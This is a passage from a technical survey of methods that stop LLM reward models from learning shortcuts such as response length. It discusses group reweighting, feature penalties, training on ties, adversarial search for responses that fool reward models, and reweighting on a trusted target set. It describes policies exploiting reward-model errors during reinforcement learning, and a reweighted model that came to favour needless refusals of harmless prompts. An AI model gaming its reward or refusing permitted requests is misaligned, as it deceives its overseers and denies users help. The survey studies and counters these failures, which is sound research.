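A developer can also form groups before training by clustering the text. TPO is a form of DPO that combines three protections: the margin penalty described above, small adversarial changes to the prompt's internal representation, and extra weight for whichever group has the highest loss. The group weighting needs a group index for every comparison. For their test of shifts in preference, Jian and Yang assigned these indices by sorting the prompts and responses into six clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. This requires no human labels, so a developer could do the same with pooled data.

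Reweighting these groups helped very little. Jian and Yang tested a change in the proportions of the six groups between training and testing, which is the kind of shift that group weights should handle best.

| Accuracy in the worst group when group proportions change | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Group weights only | 76.8% | 83.4% |

Averaged over all five test conditions, group weights raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.4 points on Qwen and 0.3 on Llama. The changes to the prompt representation raised it much more on Qwen, to 80.4% when group proportions shifted, and the full method reached 81.7%.

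The result may have been weak partly because the clusters did not differ in how often the longer response won. Clusters of similar text tend to represent topics or types of request. If the longer response wins about 90% of comparisons in every cluster, length predicts the preferred response however the clusters are weighted. The same thing happened in the first section's example, where Group DRO used the sources A and B as its groups and still relied mainly on length. The preferences in this benchmark also came from reward functions that the researchers had constructed, so the result is little evidence about disagreement between real people.

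Ramesh and colleagues used groups that were already known: people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their data came from survey questions about politics, technology, religion and other subjects, and gave the share of people in each country who chose each answer. For each country, they treated the most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the country written into the prompt.

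This experiment used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Over five runs, adding group weights improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

The weights rose for two of the five countries, for which the model's rankings were already less accurate before this stage of training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these two were Egypt and Japan, which were among the three largest groups. In that case, the problem was that their preferences were harder to learn, not that they had too little data, so giving every country equal weight would not have solved it. Simulations support this: with two artificial groups of the same size, one harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, but the worst-group objective still reduced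 the highest loss.

Without country labels, a method that reweights individual comparisons can't give different answers to people in different countries, and it protects a badly served country only if that country's comparisons have higher losses than everyone else's mistaken comparisons. But Ramesh and colleagues say that their method, which uses group labels, has no significant advantage when the groups are of similar size and difficulty, and that it can reduce average performance. They suggest minimising a mixture of the average loss and the worst-group loss, but leave open how to choose the proportions.

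### Can an algorithm discover groups of people?

According to Ramesh and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a separate reward function for each sub-population and then trains one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off one. This avoids forcing conflicting preferences into a single score. If nobody has recorded the sub-populations, an algorithm has to discover them from people's choices, and it then matters whether the data show which comparisons came from the same person.

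Suppose 70% of people choose the more detailed of two answers in 80% of comparisons, and the other 30% choose the briefer one in 80%. The detailed answer then wins 62% of the time in the pooled data, just as it would if everyone had the same mild preference for detail.

Annotator identifiers make it possible to find the groups if each person made enough choices. With ten comparisons each, most people in the larger group would choose the detailed answer about eight times, and most people in the smaller group about twice. An algorithm could assign each person to the group that matches most of their choices. It would misplace about 20% of people with one comparison each, 10% with three and 2% with ten.

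## How much does a little extra information help?

Annotator identifiers are one kind of extra information. A developer can also list suspected shortcuts, add comparisons designed so that those shortcuts fail, or collect a small set of trusted examples. Listing shortcuts requires no extra work from the people who collect the data.

### Naming the shortcuts

The PRISM method from Ye and colleagues starts from such a list and measures each feature in every response. Simple rules measure length and lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total. GPT-4o scores less mechanical features from 0 to 10, such as how much a response flatters the user. The reward model then minimises

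average of −log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K measures how similar the two responses are on the listed features:

K = Σ α_j × exp(−(difference in feature j)² / ω_j²),

where the weights α_j add up to one and ω_j sets how large a difference has to be to count. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the model's scores and each feature within a batch. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

K is 1 when two responses match on every listed feature and close to 0 when they differ a lot. Subtracting it gives matched pairs slightly more influence on training, which makes sense because the shortcuts can't help the model rank them. But K is the same whichever response is longer, so it can't correct for an advantage that one response gets from its length. Its effect must also have been small, because Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, and at that value K increases a pair's gradient by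 at most 11%.

R penalizes reliance on the shortcuts directly, but it was weak too. Its weight, λ₂, also peaked at 0.1, so relying on one feature adds at most 0.1 to the loss. In the 1,000 comparisons from the first section, using length as well as quality lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.25, so the model would still gain by using length. If the longer response won only 60% of the time, using length would lower the loss by only about 0.01, and a penalty of this size could outweigh that gain.

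R can also penalise a correlation that should exist. Complete answers are rarely short, so even a perfect reward model's scores would correlate somewhat with length. One of the features that Ye and colleagues extracted was helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o, and a reward model is supposed to reward helpfulness.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 800,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. It scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best rival they list and 84.7 for a Bradley–Terry model from the group that assembled the data. More than half of the gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from the reasoning category. The paper gives no error bars, so the 0.8-point lead over the best rival may be noise.

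On RM-Bench, a Llama 3.1 version averaged 71.0%, the highest in the paper's table and 0.9 points above the next model. But it scored 90.6% on easy comparisons and 46.9% on hard ones, where another model reached 53.0%. The 44-point gap means that the model still relied heavily on style.

This seems to conflict with another of their results, that the model's scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Both can be true, because reward scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt. If scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt for other reasons, that variation can hide a preference for the longer response within each prompt. Formatting, which RM-Bench also varies, was not one of the listed features.

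Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts beforehand, and that using a language model to measure them can be expensive. The method does not penalize an unlisted shortcut unless it correlates with a listed one. Suppressing the listed shortcuts could even make the model rely more on the others, as can happen with upweighting errors.

### Adding ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead of the loss. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in possible shortcuts, and randomly label one response in each pair as preferred.

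If the model gives one response in a tie a margin of m over the other, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This is lowest at m = 0. If the responses differ only in length, the model can bring m closer to zero only by relying less on length. Its reliance on quality doesn't affect the tie, so that can stay the same.

Suppose a developer supplements the 1,000 comparisons with ties between responses that differ in length but not in quality. By a calculation that is not in the paper, length and quality have equal influence on the best model after about 390 ties, or 28% of the combined data. With more ties, the model follows quality whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy on comparisons that the shorter response won rises from 0% to 80%. Balancing the original data by discarding comparisons would remove 800 of the 1,000.

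Moya and colleagues prove a more general result for models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, as long as the margins stay small. In the simplest case, adding ties reduces the total weight on shortcuts to at most

αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its previous size, where α is the share of ordinary comparisons, and λ₀ and σ² measure how much the shortcuts vary in the ordinary comparisons and the ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and the shortcuts vary five times as much in them, the weight falls to at most 32% of what it was.

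They also prove that more data of the original kind does not remove the problem. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post by the same researchers, reports a test on a small neural network. When they reversed the shortcuts after training, the network was right about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 comparisons or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 training examples.

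In the test closest to real use, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model was fine-tuned to choose between two hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, other details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, almost always pointed to the better hotel too.

| Training data | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts uninformative | Shortcuts reversed |
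|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the shortcuts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in the shortcuts | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties improved accuracy a lot when the shortcuts stopped working and barely reduced it when they still worked. The hotels were synthetic, though, so the researchers knew exactly which were equally good.

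The main advantage of training on ties over the PRISM method is that nobody has to name the shortcuts. Training on ties weakens any shortcut in which the tied responses differ, so a varied set of ties could weaken many at once. Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to make ties: altering a known shortcut, altering several suspected ones, or pairing responses across prompts. The third way produces ties because two responses written for other prompts are about equally useless as answers to the current one.

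Finding ties among real answers is harder, because someone has to judge that two different responses are equally good. If the judges slightly overvalue length, two answers that look equal to them will often be a good short one and a slightly worse long one, and training on that pair teaches the model the judges' bias. In the discussion under their post, the researchers agree that ties can't make a model better than the most careful judgement available. But ties can still remove shortcuts that would fool a quick judge but not a careful one.

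Random labels also train the model to treat the difference as if it mattered to no one. If 30% of people really prefer shorter answers, training on tied pairs that differ in length will erase their preference along with the shortcut.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties affect training more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate that the gradient from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin the model gives it, so a tie with a margin of zero has no effect. They propose training an ordinary model first and then using only the ties with the largest margins in either direction. Selecting these ties takes one pass of the model over the pool. They prove that this is the best selection rule based on margins alone if the differences between tied responses follow a particular normal distribution.

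With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed shortcuts was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the better response was always the safer one, and the researchers had added more of one emoji to it in most training pairs. Choosing the ties this way raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. A rule that needs more computation, because it estimates how each tie would change the whole model, did no better in either task.

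These ties came from copying the preferred response and changing only its shortcut features, so the two responses matched almost exactly in quality. If people judged which pairs were ties, some pairs would include a response that really is better, and a model that detects quality would give those pairs large margins too. If 100 of 1,000 ties were false in this way, and the model responded more strongly to quality than to the remaining shortcuts, the 100 largest margins could belong mostly to false ties. Training on them would then weaken the model's use of quality. Upweighting errors has the same weakness. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

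### Adding responses that fool the model

Developers can also search for bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate this search with Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but another reward model gives a low score. They pair about 1,000 of these responses, labeled as rejected, with ordinary responses labeled as chosen. They then add the pairs to the training data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer finds such responses.

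The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the responses these models rewarded had no punctuation or contained random text. With a reward model trained by Adv-RM, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit the reward model's errors.

Adv-RM needs no new human labels because it assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation where a third reward model defined true quality. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the responses found by the search, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses, so mild disagreement barely predicts quality.

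This search is useful against strange failures, but probably less useful against shortcuts in pooled data. In the simulation, the two reward models trained on the same comparisons in different orders. If both had learned to reward length, they would agree about padded answers, and the search would not favor them. A second reward model trained on data with different shortcuts would make the search more informative, but the developer would then need to know something about where the data came from.

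### Collecting a small target set

A small set of trusted comparisons from the situation that matters can be used to set the weights on a much larger training pool. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* starts with equal weights on all the training comparisons and trains a reward model. It then calculates how the loss on the trusted set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more, raises or lowers the weights accordingly, and trains again. This takes a lot of computation because it traces the effect of each weight through many steps of training.

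The researchers used 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, the site that runs Chatbot Arena, and a target set of 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. On separate test comparisons of the same kind, the loss was 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. If a model were equally confident about every pair and its confidence matched its accuracy, it would be right about 62% of the time at a loss of 0.663 and about 75% of the time at a loss of 0.557.

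They also compared learned weights with methods that estimate which training comparisons are useful and discard the rest. The learned weights reached a loss of 0.578 in that test, compared with 0.619 for the best selection method. When the selection methods discarded most of the data, the remaining comparisons tended to have longer chosen responses, so careless selection can create a length shortcut.

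Trusted comparisons can be used to choose weights or trained on directly. The researchers tested different numbers of trusted comparisons with a pool of 33,000 others, and the test loss was always lowest when they kept 250 for choosing weights and trained on the rest. A developer who already has some trusted data may therefore need to set aside only a small part of it.

Most of the experiments used a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, but the weights learned on it also improved models with up to 7 billion. A simple formula that predicted each weight from the text of the comparison did about as well as learning each weight separately, and could be applied to new comparisons.

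A target set can separate cases that error-based methods can't distinguish. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the 2,200 errors were 300 neglected cases and 1,900 wrong labels. Giving more weight to the neglected cases would lower the loss on a target set that includes the same group, while giving more weight to the wrong labels would raise it. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The learned weights for these comparisons fell during training, and in almost all cases the model regained the accuracy it had lost because of the bad data.

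However, the set has to come from the target distribution. A random sample of the pool has the pool's shortcuts, so weights chosen on it would preserve them. If the longer response wins 90% of the time in the pool and half the time in the target set, 100 target comparisons would be enough to reveal the difference, because the standard error would be 5 percentage points. Knowing which situations to sample is harder than collecting enough comparisons.

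The choice of target can itself introduce a shortcut. In another experiment, the researchers chose weights to make the reward model's average scores rank language models in the same order as people did. In nine tests on language models left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. But Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models already favour the writers people usually like, and this target would encourage that shortcut.

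### Aiming the weights at a particular bias

Wang and colleagues, whose reweighting raised accuracy on hard RM-Bench comparisons from 42.4% to 56.6%, found the weights in a different way. They sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and measured each copy's loss on every training comparison and on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training comparison is minus the covariance of the two losses across the copies. If the losses rise and fall together, giving the comparison more weight should reduce the benchmark loss.

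They then solved for the smallest change in the training comparisons' weights that would raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones, as should happen when a model stops relying on style. About 5% of the training comparisons got negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those.

The effect varied a lot between categories.

| RM-Bench category | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
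|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 65.5% | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 73.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 77.3% | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% |

In chat, the gap between easy and hard disappeared, and accuracy when styles matched rose from 73.2% to 74.3%. In code, nothing changed. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, the model got much worse at preferring an answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a small class of training comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Penalising length had also taught the model to prefer short refusals.

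They then set a separate target for each category, 15 in all. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, but accuracy on easy ones fell by 5.6 points instead of 14.0, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. RewardBench 2 is a better guide to whether the model improved in general, because RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the test. The model's RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points with the 15 targets and by 1.4 with the original three.

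The weights did more than penalise length. Their correlation with the difference in length was only −0.23, and weights based on length alone overcorrected, with a much larger loss on RewardBench 2. A few thousand examples sorted by style can therefore provide more information than the name of the shortcut, but creating them required knowing which styles to vary.

### Would reasons or causal models avoid the need for labels?

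Raters could also write down why they chose a response. When the shorter response wins, a brief explanation could show whether it was more accurate, whether the rater likes short answers, or whether the rater clicked the wrong button. But people don't always know their own reasons. Someone swayed by length may say the longer answer was more thorough, and a model trained on that explanation would learn to favor longer answers even more strongly.

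Another approach is to design a network that separates the causes of a preference from features that only correlate with it. The theorem of Lin and colleagues also covers this kind of causal representation learning, so a guarantee that the network has found the causes requires information beyond the pool, such as the known environments that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* uses. When a causal method for reward models has such a guarantee, the first thing to check is whether it assumes environment labels, recorded facts about users, or a known division of the features into causes and shortcuts.

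### Which records are worth keeping?

Much of this information is easy to record during data collection and very hard to recover later. Arena's data, for instance, already include the name of the model that wrote each response.

For a method like ZIN, a useful record must help identify the shortcuts but add nothing to the prediction of the choice beyond what the features that really matter provide. No record is certain to meet both conditions. The assessments in this table are judgements based on these conditions, not experimental results.

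| Record | What it could reveal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote each response | Reliance on the style of popular models | Better models write better answers, so the name may also predict the choice |
| Date | Shortcuts that changed as the response models changed | The instructions to raters may have changed too |
| Prompt source | Shortcuts that are stronger for some tasks | People may want different things from different tasks |
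| Annotator code | Habits of individual raters | Raters differ in care and taste, both of which affect the choice |
| Order on the screen, if random | A preference for the first response | It reveals no other shortcut |

The name of the model that wrote each response is probably the most useful of these. A developer can reduce the risk in the table by recording only whether the same model wrote both responses. Like the split between opening and later turns in the PRISM dataset, this split exposes a reliance on style, and it doesn't reveal which answer came from the better model. The full names are still worth keeping for tests on held-out models.

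Dates and prompt sources are riskier to use. The date works well if only the shortcuts changed over time, as in ZIN's synthetic test. But if a company also told its raters at some point to check facts more carefully, the method could discard quality as unstable, because its effect on the ratings changed too.

An annotator code is a poor fit for ZIN, but it lets a developer match repeated comparisons, test on people the model has never seen, and distinguish a person who consistently prefers brief answers from one who makes random mistakes. A random code is enough, so the dataset doesn't need anyone's name. Like the recruitment wave in Community Alignment, the code does not explain why people differ.

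Two other easy additions are a button for "about the same" and a rating of how strong each preference is. The button identifies candidate ties, though these are only as reliable as the raters' judgement. The strength rating helps identify the choices that people are least likely to make again if asked the same question.

A collector can also create a suitable record on purpose, with one extra instruction and one extra column in the data. For a random half of the prompts, the collector could ask the response model for two answers of similar length, and record which prompts these are. Because the assignment is random, it can't be related to who the raters are or how careful they are. If length doesn't predict choices in that half but predicts 90% of them in the other, the best margin for length is 0 in the first half and 2.2 in the second. That is a much clearer contrast than between sources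 A and B in the first section. This method would reveal only reliance on length, and only if people don't really care about length.
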